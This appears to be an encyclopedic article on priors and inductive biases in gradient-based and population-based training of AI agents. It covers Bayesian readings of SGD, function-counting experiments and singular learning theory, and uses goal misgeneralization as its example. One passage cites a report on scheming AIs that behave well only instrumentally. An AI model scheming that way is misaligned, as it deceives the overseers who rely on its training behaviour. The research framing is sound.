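# Priors and inductive biases in gradient-based and population-based training of AI agents

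## What a prior and an inductive bias mean in the training of an agent

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning process to one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and many settings of those weights reproduce the same training data but give different answers on new inputs. For agents, which are systems that observe an environment and choose actions in it, this means that two agents with identical training records may pursue different goals once conditions change. Some researchers describe training as approximate Bayesian inference, in which case the inductive bias would amount to a prior probability over possible agents. Others trace much of the bias to the algorithm that searches for the weights.

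### Two goals with the same reward

A standard example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In the version that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. In a simpler case, it lies there in every training maze. One policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) might send the mouse to the cheese, while another might send it to the corner. Both earn the same reward in every training maze, and they behave differently only when the cheese is moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the experimenters moved the cheese, and the mouse ignored it and went to the usual corner.

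Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal (the corner) is also optimal for the intended one (the cheese). A few distinguishing mazes may not rule out policies that pursue the corner, because training in practice stops at policies that are nearly optimal. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the corner in every maze is still acceptable. For example, if training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, one distinguishing maze in a hundred is too few to rule out such a policy. The theorem guarantees only that such a policy exists, and the probability that training returns it depends on the inductive bias.

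### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how probabilities should change with evidence:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and makes the posteriors add up to one.

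Suppose the two hypotheses are the two policies, with an invented prior of 0.8 for "go to the corner" and 0.2 for "go to the cheese", and the data are that the mouse reached the cheese in every training maze. When the cheese is in the corner, both policies are certain to reach it, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however many such mazes are added. Now suppose the mouse also reaches the cheese in a maze where it is elsewhere, which a corner-seeking mouse would do by chance one time in ten. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the corner policy and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the cheese policy. Dividing by their sum gives the cheese policy a posterior of about 0.71. A second such maze raises it to about 0.96, so two mazes that distinguish the policies are enough to outweigh the prior.

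Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) use the strictest form of this set-up in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, a study of neural-network classifiers. Their likelihood is 1 for a function that labels every training example correctly and 0 for any other. All differences in posterior probability among the functions with likelihood 1 therefore come from the prior.

### Reading a loss as a likelihood

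Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data, usually without explicit reference to probabilities of hypotheses. Many common losses, however, are negative logarithms of likelihoods. For a classifier, the cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, as *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105, and if it gives 0.5, the loss is 0.693. Probabilities of independent examples multiply and their logarithms add, so a total loss of 0.799 over two such examples corresponds to a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Squared error is also a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant, if one assumes that the targets have Gaussian noise.

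Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule, with the weights w as the hypothesis, gives

−log P(w | D) = −log P(D | w) − log P(w) + constant

The term with the data is the loss, and the term with the prior acts as a regulariser, an extra penalty on some weight settings. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, known as weight decay. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) describes this correspondence. A developer who uses weight decay is therefore putting a prior on the weights, even if they don't think of it that way.

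Rewards fit this scheme less easily, because a reward is not the probability of anything. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, borrow a principle from control theory under which probability is proportional to exp(−cost). Their cost is the regret, the gap between the reward that a policy earns and the best reward available. One obstacle remains. A recorded run through the maze shows how well the policy that produced it performs, and Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every other policy as well. Elliott and colleagues therefore reweight each run by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the recorded actions under the candidate policy, and that of the same actions under the policy that took them. If the candidate would have produced the sequence twice as often, the run counts double. The maze's own dynamics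 cancel out of the ratio. The result is a generalised posterior

P(w | D) ∝ exp(−nβG(w)) × P(w)

where n is the number of runs, G(w) the estimated regret and β a positive constant that the analyst picks. Two policies with equal regret keep the ratio that the prior gave them, just as in the numerical example. But the scale is partly a convention. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged and yet makes this posterior sharper, so "the posterior" of a reward-trained agent is less definite than that of a classifier.

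### Priors over weights and priors over functions

The prior in these formulas is over weights, but weights matter only through the function the network computes, which for an agent is its policy. The parameter-function map, as Mingard and colleagues call it, assigns a function to each weight setting. The prior probability of a function is the total prior probability of all the weight settings that map to it, or equivalently, the chance that a network with weights drawn from the prior computes that function.

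A uniform prior over a model's weights can give a non-uniform prior over the functions it computes. Suppose a model outputs a × b × x, where x is the input and the weights a and b are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of the four settings of the weights has probability one quarter. Three of them give the function that always outputs zero and one gives the function that returns x, so the prior over functions favors the zero function three to one.

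Wilson (2020) concludes in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the prior over functions is the one that matters, and that a vague prior over weights can induce a highly structured prior over functions when combined with a structured architecture. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) offer some evidence in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They drew random weights for a small image network, LeNet-5, and compared its outputs on pairs of handwritten digits. Before any training, the outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They also cite an earlier result in which passing photographs through an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. Neither result concerns goals. For the mouse, nobody has written down a prior on "go to the corner". That prior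 follows from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, and somebody would have to measure it.

Wilson and Izmailov distinguish this preference from support, the range of data sets to which a model gives nonzero probability. A network flexible enough to memorise random labels has wide support, but it may still put most of its prior probability on simple functions.

### Inductive bias in general

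In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the training examples. Gordon and Desjardins quote this definition and then broaden it. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines an algorithm's inductive bias more formally, as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the training data and a new input, the algorithm's prediction logically follows. Such assumptions are necessary because the data alone do not imply any answer for an input they do not contain.

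These definitions do not mention probability, but Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) note in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that in a Bayesian model the bias usually takes the form of a prior. In other models it may lie in a regulariser, the architecture, the order in which a curriculum presents examples, or the optimisation algorithm. Carlsmith applies the idea to an agent's goals in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training produces agents that behave well only as a means to some further end. He points out that a strong enough bias can lead training to favour a model that does slightly worse on the training data, much as scientists sometimes keep a simpler theory even though it fits the data less well.

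Some inductive biases cannot be fully expressed as priors. For a single data set, one can always construct a prior by giving each solution the probability that training gives it. But a genuine prior must be fixed before the data arrive, and the same prior must apply to every data set. Bayes' rule also gives the same posterior for independent examples in any order. If an agent sees easy mazes before hard ones and ends up with a different policy than it would have reached in the reverse order, then part of its inductive bias is not a prior over policies. The same holds if changing only the optimiser changes the outcome. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes such cases in forecasting from noisy financial data, where optimisers reach statistically indistinguishable test errors but learn different functions.

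### How training changes an agent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights. At each step it uses a small random batch of data to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how, with steps of constant size, the weights first approach an optimum and then bounce around near it. They settle if the steps shrink. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, so the starting point influences the end point. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient descent tends to end at solutions with small weights, because a large network has so many good solutions that one probably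 lies near the starting weights, which are close to zero. An algorithm that took very large steps would lose this tendency.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning also follows a gradient, but nobody supplies the correct action. The agent acts, the environment returns rewards, and the algorithm estimates from them how to change the weights. In the REINFORCE method, which Elliott and colleagues use, the gradient of the expected reward is the average over runs of

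Σ (reward from step t onwards) × ∇ log π(action at t | observation)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an action and the sum runs over the steps of a run. Each action that the agent took thus receives a push towards higher probability in proportion to the reward that followed. When the mouse walks up and left and finds cheese, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced those moves. That may be a response to the cheese or a response to the corner, depending on where the weights already stand. The policy also generates its own data: a mouse that never leaves the route to the corner never observes what other routes would have earned.

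Population-based methods train many agents at once. Each round, the algorithm scores every agent, discards the low scorers, and replaces them with copies of the rest whose weights it has randomly altered. It needs no gradient. Evolution strategies are closely related, but they perturb a single set of weights in many random directions and move it towards the perturbations that scored best. Selection depends only on scores, so if 80 agents seek the corner, 20 seek the cheese, and all score equally, selection on average leaves the proportions unchanged, although chance may eliminate either type. The inductive bias then comes from the make-up of the first generation and from how easily random changes turn one policy into another.

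### Three claims that training is Bayesian

To compare the results of any of these methods with a posterior, one needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the posterior P gives the corner policy 0.8 and the cheese policy 0.2, while actual training runs, Q, produce each half the time. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Exchanging the two distributions gives about 0.22, so the measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When a simple Q is fitted to a complicated P by minimising KL(Q‖P), the penalty is large for putting probability where P has almost none and small for missing one of P's peaks. *Bayesian GAN* (2017) cites this as the reason such approximations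 tend to centre on a single peak.

The statement that training is Bayesian can mean at least three things. One is the sampling claim, that over many training runs each function turns up about as often as its posterior probability predicts. With the invented numbers above, about 80 runs in 100 would produce a corner-seeker. Mingard and colleagues examine a claim of this kind by training many networks from random starting weights, typically between ten thousand and a million per experiment, and counting the functions that result. A variant concerns the path of a single long run. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if its gradient noise had the right strength, and that strength were the same in every direction and at every point.

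The point-estimate claim is that a single trained model summarises the posterior well. Minimising a regularised loss yields the weights with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. Wilson calls this procedure "not at all Bayesian", even though it has a prior and a posterior, because it relies on a single hypothesis. Wilson and Izmailov allow that it approximates Bayesian inference acceptably when the posterior has a single sharp peak, but they expect modern networks to have diffuse posteriors because the data are compatible with many hypotheses. The most probable weights also need not compute the most probable function. In the toy model with weights a and b, before any data arrive, all four weight settings are equally probable, but the zero function is three times as probable as the only other function.

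The belief-updating claim is about what the agent does after training, with its weights fixed. For example, a mouse that cannot see the cheese in a maze might have to infer its position from smells. The claim is true of the mouse if it behaves as though it held probabilities for the possible positions and revised them by Bayes' rule at each new smell. The hypotheses are states of the maze, and the prior is the mouse's expectation about where cheese tends to be. In the sampling and point-estimate claims, the hypotheses are weight settings or functions, and the prior belongs to the training process.

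These claims are logically independent. If the posterior is spread evenly over a thousand policies, a training process could sample from it perfectly, yet every model it returned would be a poor summary of it. If the posterior instead puts 95% on one policy and 5% on another, an optimiser that always returned the first would give a good point estimate but would never show the second. Either process might return a mouse that walks up and left whatever it observes and has no beliefs to update. Conversely, if the mouse can only find the cheese reliably by weighing smells correctly, a crude evolutionary search might eventually produce one that does so, even though the search did not sample from a posterior.

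## The view that gradient training approximates Bayesian sampling

Training provably samples from a Bayesian posterior for one family of algorithms. The evidence that the optimisers developers ordinarily use do the same is empirical, and comes mainly from training the same network many thousands of times and counting how often each function results. Those who hold this view conclude that a network's inductive bias comes mostly from its architecture and the distribution of its starting weights, and that gradient descent adds only corrections.

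### Gradient descent with added noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with extra random noise in every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that with the right amount of noise and a shrinking step size, the weights converge to samples from the posterior. With N training examples, a batch of n and step size ε, the update is

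w ← w + (ε/2) × [∇ log P(w) + (N/n) Σ ∇ log P(xᵢ | w)] + ξ

where the sum runs over the batch and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance ε. The factor N/n scales the batch up to the size of the full data set. The random choice of batch is a second source of noise, but its variance shrinks as ε² while that of ξ shrinks only as ε, so ξ dominates once the steps are small.

The long-run distribution follows from balancing two flows of probability. Let U(w) = −log P(D | w) − log P(w), and let p(w) be the density of weights over many independent runs. The gradient carries probability downhill, which gives a flow of −½p∇U. The noise carries it from crowded regions to empty ones, which gives a flow of −½∇p. The distribution stops changing when the two cancel:

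p∇U + ∇p = 0, so ∇ log p = −∇U, so p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

This is the posterior.

Work on neural networks usually writes the weight decay γ and the noise level T separately:

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + γw) + √(2Tη) ξ

Here L is the loss, η the step size and ξ standard Gaussian noise. The same balance gives

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T) × exp(−γ‖w‖²/(2T))

The first factor is the likelihood at "temperature" T, and a lower temperature makes it sharper. The second is a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ, as also set out in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025). The noise level T therefore affects both the likelihood and the prior. With weight decay γ = 0.001 and T = 0.0001, the prior variance is 0.1, and halving T without changing γ reduces it to 0.05. If L is the average negative log-likelihood over N examples, T = 1/N gives the ordinary posterior. Without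 weight decay there is no proper prior, and the weights may drift indefinitely along a flat valley of the loss.

The derivation does not require L to be a log-likelihood. If L is minus the expected reward of a policy, and its gradient estimates are unbiased, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp(reward/T) times the prior. This distribution has the same form as the generalised posterior of Elliott and colleagues.

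### SGD with a constant step size

Ordinary SGD has no injected noise, but its random batches make its gradients noisy. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei worked out when this batch noise can replace injected noise. They assume that the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance at all the weights SGD visits, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic around the minimum. Under these assumptions, the weights in SGD with a constant step size settle into a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum.

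In a single direction with curvature a, noise variance b² per example and batch size S, the variance of that distribution is εb²/(2Sa). The posterior variance is 1/(Na). The two are equal when the step size ε is 2S/(Nb²), which is 0.02 for N = 10,000 examples, S = 100 and b² = 1.

SGD usually uses one step size for every direction in weight space. The step size that minimises the KL divergence from the posterior depends on the noise variance b² averaged over all directions, so the match is exact only if the noise is equally strong in each. For example, suppose two directions have noise variances of 1 and 3, and the noise and the curvature share the same axes. The variance of SGD is then half that of the posterior in the quieter direction and one and a half times that of the posterior in the noisier one. Multiplying each gradient by a suitable matrix, proportional to the inverse of the noise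 covariance, yields exact posterior samples, but the memory needed for a full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the size of the distribution but not its shape.

Mandt and colleagues tested the predicted covariance on a linear regression for wine quality and found a close match. But *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a finding that the assumptions about the noise and the shape of the loss often fail for two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

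The result also describes only how SGD spreads out inside one bowl of the loss surface. Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that in the earlier phase of search, their assumptions often fail and little can be said in general. Whether a mouse learns to seek cheese or the corner probably depends more on which bowl the weights reach than on where in the bowl they end up.

### Zero noise and infinite time

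In principle SGLD also determines how much time the weights spend in each bowl, because the noise eventually carries them over any finite barrier. This typically takes time exponential in the barrier's height divided by the temperature. For a barrier of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.01, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At a temperature of 0.001 it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

For this reason, the limits of zero noise and infinite time need not commute. If the temperature stays fixed while training runs forever, the distribution of the weights converges to the posterior regardless of where they started. Lowering the temperature slowly enough afterwards concentrates the weights on the minima with the most posterior mass. If the noise goes to zero before the time goes to infinity, training becomes plain gradient descent, which settles at the bottom of the basin it started in and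 stays there.

Consider two minima that both have zero loss and the same prior density. One has curvature 1 in each of k directions, and the other has curvature 100. Near a minimum with curvature a, the posterior mass is

∫ exp(−a‖w‖²/(2T)) dw = (2πT/a)^(k/2)

The ratio of the two masses is 100^(k/2), or 10^k to 1 in favour of the flatter minimum. For k = 10, that is ten billion to one. The temperature cancels, so the ratio is the same however little noise there is. But if half of all starting points lie in the bowl around each minimum, gradient descent without noise ends at each minimum half the time, whatever the value of k.

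Real networks also have directions in which the loss does not curve at all, where this formula would give infinite mass. Singular learning theory handles them with the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls.

### Very wide networks

Another exact result concerns the prior over functions. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units. If the weights are random and independent, so are the contributions, and their sum becomes Gaussian in the limit of infinitely many units. Several groups proved versions of this for deep, convolutional and residual networks, as Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) explain in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. For any finite set of inputs, the outputs of an infinitely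 wide random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so the prior over functions is a Gaussian process. Its covariance, called the kernel, depends only on the architecture and the variances of the weights and biases.

One can compute a Gaussian process posterior without training a network. Suppose a network labels an image 1 if its output is positive and 0 otherwise, and the kernel gives the outputs for two images a correlation of 0.9. A random network then gives both images the same label with probability ½ + arcsin(0.9)/π, or about 0.86. If the first image is known to have label 1, then by Bayes' rule the second also has label 1 with probability 0.86. If the outputs were uncorrelated, this probability would be 0.5, and the first label would provide no information about the second.

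Göring and colleagues show, however, that a network cannot learn features in the infinite-width limit, because each hidden unit keeps its prior distribution of weights and so does not adapt to the task. They trained networks of 512 hidden units with SGLD on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether a few chosen input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Beyond a critical number of examples, the networks abruptly aligned with the relevant bits and their error fell fast, while the infinite-width theory predicted only slow, smooth improvement.

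SGLD still samples from a posterior in these finite networks, but not from the Gaussian process posterior. Göring and colleagues matched the learning curves quantitatively with a theory that treats the hidden units as independent and lets the data adjust the prior variance for each input bit. Feature learning is therefore compatible with the Bayesian view, but it is a reason not to approximate real networks as infinitely wide.

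Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, use the same approach to isolate what an architecture contributes to the prior. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. Unrolled in time, it looks like a deep feedforward network, except that a feedforward network has separate weights for each layer. When the training data specified the correct output at only some steps, the recurrent network interpolated sensibly between them, while the feedforward network's outputs reverted towards the mean. Bauer and colleagues also caution that SGLD is a naive approximation of SGD, because it replaces the structured noise of batches with uncorrelated noise.

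### The bias towards simple functions

In the SGLD results, the weight decay and the noise determine the prior, and the starting weights do not affect it. In research on the function prior, the prior comes from the distribution of the starting weights. The two priors coincide if T/γ equals the variance of the starting weights, but ordinary training does not ensure this. If the starting distribution still predicts what training produces, the reason cannot be that training has run long enough to reach equilibrium, because at equilibrium the outcome would no longer depend on the starting weights.

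A single artificial neuron gives a simple example of such a prior. With binary inputs A and B, it outputs 1 if xA + yB + z is positive, where x and y are weights and z is a bias. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post that summarises this research, drew all three parameters uniformly from a cube centred on zero and calculated by hand what fraction of the cube produces each function. The function that always outputs 1 has probability 13/48, "A or B" has 2/48, and "A and B" has 1/48. The constant function is the simplest of the three and by far the most probable, but "or" is twice as probable as "and" even though neither is obviously simpler.

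Valle Pérez and colleagues argue for a general rule. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose a short program can describe the network and its distribution of starting weights, and so compute how probable each function is. One can then give short codewords to probable functions and long codewords to improbable ones, using about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for function f. The program and the codeword together describe f, so K(f) cannot be much larger than their combined length. Rearranging gives an upper limit on P(f) that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Since nobody can compute K(f) in general, the usable version of the bound is

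P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is a computable estimate of complexity, such as the length of a compressed description, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on the function. If a were 1 and b were 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits could have a probability of at most about one in a million.

The argument requires that the parameter-function map be simple compared with the functions it produces, and that many weight settings give the same function. It rules out high probabilities for complex functions but doesn't guarantee them for simple ones. It also doesn't prove that a given map is biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues claim only that any bias would follow the bound, and they used experiments to show that neural networks are biased.

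Their main test used a network with two hidden layers of 40 units and seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input patterns and so 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure based on how well a string of outputs compresses. Other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. The frequencies fitted a law under which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

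A bias of this kind helps a network generalise if the true function is also simple. To quantify this, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about error on new data that depends on how probable the training labels were under the prior. For a learner that samples from the posterior and fits m training examples perfectly, it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

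where P(U) is the prior probability of all functions that fit the training data. For a convolutional network with 10,000 training examples, the bound on the error was 13.4% for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 48.5% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), against actual errors of 2.3% and 32.0%. The bound is loose, but it ranked the data sets correctly and rose with the true error as the experimenters randomised more of the labels. Working backwards from 13.4%, the prior probability of the correct MNIST labels is roughly e⁻¹⁴³⁰. An average labelling of 10,000 images has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁶⁹³¹, so the prior favours the correct labels by an enormous factor.

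The bound applies to a posterior sampler, while the measured errors come from SGD-like training, so their agreement is indirect evidence that the sampler and the training behave alike. Valle Pérez and colleagues also compared the two directly on the seven-input network, using two variants of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero error on the task. They found close agreement with some scatter. Mingard and co-authors later extended the argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which cites older formal versions of the razor such as minimum description length.

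### Counting what optimisers return

The largest of these comparisons comes from Mingard and colleagues. In the central experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left the network classifying every training image correctly. Then they recorded the network's labels on 100 test images and treated this string of 100 zeros and ones as the function. They repeated the process a million times with plain SGD.

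They estimated the posterior using the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network. Estimating it directly would have required drawing random weights until a network happened to label all 10,000 training images correctly, which is infeasible. With squared-error loss, they could sample directly from the Gaussian process's posterior, and they drew a million functions. With cross-entropy loss, they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, which made the estimates less accurate.

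About 10³⁰ functions, or ways to label the 100 test images, are compatible with perfect training accuracy. Yet the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's posterior samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

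The probability of a function under the Gaussian process fell roughly exponentially with the number of test images it got wrong. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ possible labellings makes three errors or fewer, so neither method would have found such a labelling without a bias this strong.

Mingard and colleagues found strong correlations in several other settings too:

- For convolutional networks on images of clothing, adding max-pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch) made the most accurate function more probable under both the Gaussian process and the optimiser.
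- For a recurrent network that classified film reviews, the correlation was reasonable, with 45,000 training reviews and only 50 test reviews.
- For a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere, with 301 training examples, it was fairly good.

The optimisers also differed, and Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order. Adam and Adagrad, two variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight, produced similar distributions. So did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate reduced it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, raising the batch size had the opposite effect. These differences are small compared with thirty orders of magnitude, but the increase in batch size with Adam and cross-entropy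 loss more than doubled the test error.

The agreement was much worse when 20% of the training labels were random. The functions found by both methods still held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of training runs ended on one of them. The other runs found functions that were improbable under the posterior. Average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

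Mingard and colleagues attribute both the success and the failure to the shape of the loss. A function's posterior probability reflects the volume of weights that compute it, while the probability that the optimiser finds it reflects the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the basins probably differ in the same direction. With random labels the volumes differ less, so other influences on the optimiser become noticeable.

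This works for the two minima with curvatures 1 and 100 in one dimension if the loss at each point is the lower of the two parabolas and training starts at a random point between the minima. The parabolas cross ten elevenths of the way from the flat minimum to the sharp one, so gradient descent reaches the flat minimum ten times as often, exactly as the posterior predicts for k = 1. If the sharp minimum instead sat at the bottom of a wide funnel, gradient descent would reach it far more often than the posterior predicts. The argument from volumes thus assumes that minima with larger volumes also have wider basins, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

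Mingard and colleagues compare gradient training to evolution, where random mutation tends to reach common structures first. For RNA molecules, the chance that a random sequence folds into a given shape roughly predicts how often evolution arrives at that shape. This analogy fits their experiments better than SGLD does, because they stopped training as soon as it reached zero error, long before any equilibrium.

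Some newer evidence comes from a transformer component. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer, which computes each output as a weighted mix of the items in a sequence. Its task was to copy the preceding item. They derived a posterior over attention patterns and found that the most probable pattern jumps at around 300 training sequences, from attending to everything equally to attending to the preceding item. Networks trained by Bayesian sampling jumped as predicted, and so did networks trained with Adam, an ordinary optimiser. For linear attention, a simpler variant, the theory predicts a gradual change instead. The agreement is about how the solution depends on the amount of data, not how often each of many possible solutions turns up.

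### What the counts leave open

The experiments by Mingard and colleagues all use binary classification and test sets of at most about 100 examples. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so a million runs would become a trillion. The method also counts two functions as the same if they give the same labels on the small test set, even if they differ on other inputs. In the mouse example, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker would count as one function if the cheese were in the corner in every test maze.

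Agreement to within a factor of ten is also a weak standard for rare outcomes. A function with a posterior probability of 0.5% could appear in 4% of training runs and still count as a good match. That difference hardly affects average test error, but it would matter to a developer estimating how often training produces an agent with a particular unintended goal.

Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior using the theory of infinitely wide networks. They used wide layers to reduce the discrepancy, but they did not sample the posterior of the finite networks they trained. Their comparison with another infinite-width theory, the neural tangent kernel, shows that the choice of approximation matters. The kernel describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error of 1.69% was close to that of SGD, but the functions it found accounted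 for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two methods find the same functions. More direct tests compare trained networks with randomly drawn networks that fit the same data. They test the volume hypothesis, the claim that training finds good solutions mainly because they fill more of weight space.

A commenter under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objected that the experiments do not measure Kolmogorov complexity, which covers every computable way of compressing a function. Mingard and colleagues instead used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which detects only certain repetitions, and, for images, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that lie close to a point where the label changes. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here, but said he refers to it because the bound comes from it and holds fairly accurately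 for several practical measures. Neither Lempel–Ziv complexity nor the critical sample ratio shows whether "go to the cheese" is simpler than "go to the corner" for a network that receives a maze as pixels.

Participants in the same forum discussions disagreed about the word "Bayesian" after Mingard called neural networks "fundamentally Bayesian" in a post. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calls this description reasonable but indirect, and describes the discovery as training selecting functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weights that compute them. Other readers thought the label distracted from the main result, that architecture and initialisation explain generalisation better than SGD does.

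Sampling from the functions that fit the data, in proportion to their volume, is mathematically equivalent to sampling from a posterior with a 0–1 likelihood. But this equivalence concerns only how functions are sampled, whereas many people understand a Bayesian system as one that updates its own beliefs.

One defender of the term conceded that the equivalence also depends on where training starts. If every weight in a standard network starts at zero, the hidden units all receive the same update at every step and stay identical, so training cannot reach most of the functions that have probability under a broad prior.

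## Singular learning theory and the trade between accuracy and complexity

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe developed it, and other researchers now apply it to neural networks. Its central result relates the posterior probability of a region of weight space to how well the best weights there fit the data and how much volume the nearly-as-good weights around them fill. With few examples, the posterior concentrates on simple solutions that fit the data roughly. As examples accumulate, it can shift, often abruptly, to complex solutions that fit better. Researchers conjecture that ordinary training follows a similar course.

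### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change of the parameters in each direction. If a small change in some direction has no effect on the predictions, the matrix has no inverse and the model is singular.

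The two-weight model that outputs a × b × x is singular when a and b can take any value, because doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. If the output has Gaussian noise, the Fisher information matrix is proportional to the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero for every a and b.

Larger networks have many more such directions. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that if all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can change freely. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also lists symmetries and scaling invariances among the causes.

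Textbook Bayesian theory assumes a regular model. With n examples and d weights, the posterior then shrinks to a Gaussian around a single best setting. Its width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n, so its volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). The formula for the posterior mass also divides by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is zero in a singular model. The true posterior mass is finite, but it spreads along curves and surfaces of equally good weights, and the exponent d/2 overstates how many constraints the data place on the weights.

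### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) replaces d/2. Let V(c) be the prior volume of the weights near a solution whose expected loss exceeds that of the solution by at most c. As c goes to zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ × (log(1/c))^(m−1)

up to a constant factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m is its multiplicity, which has a much weaker effect.

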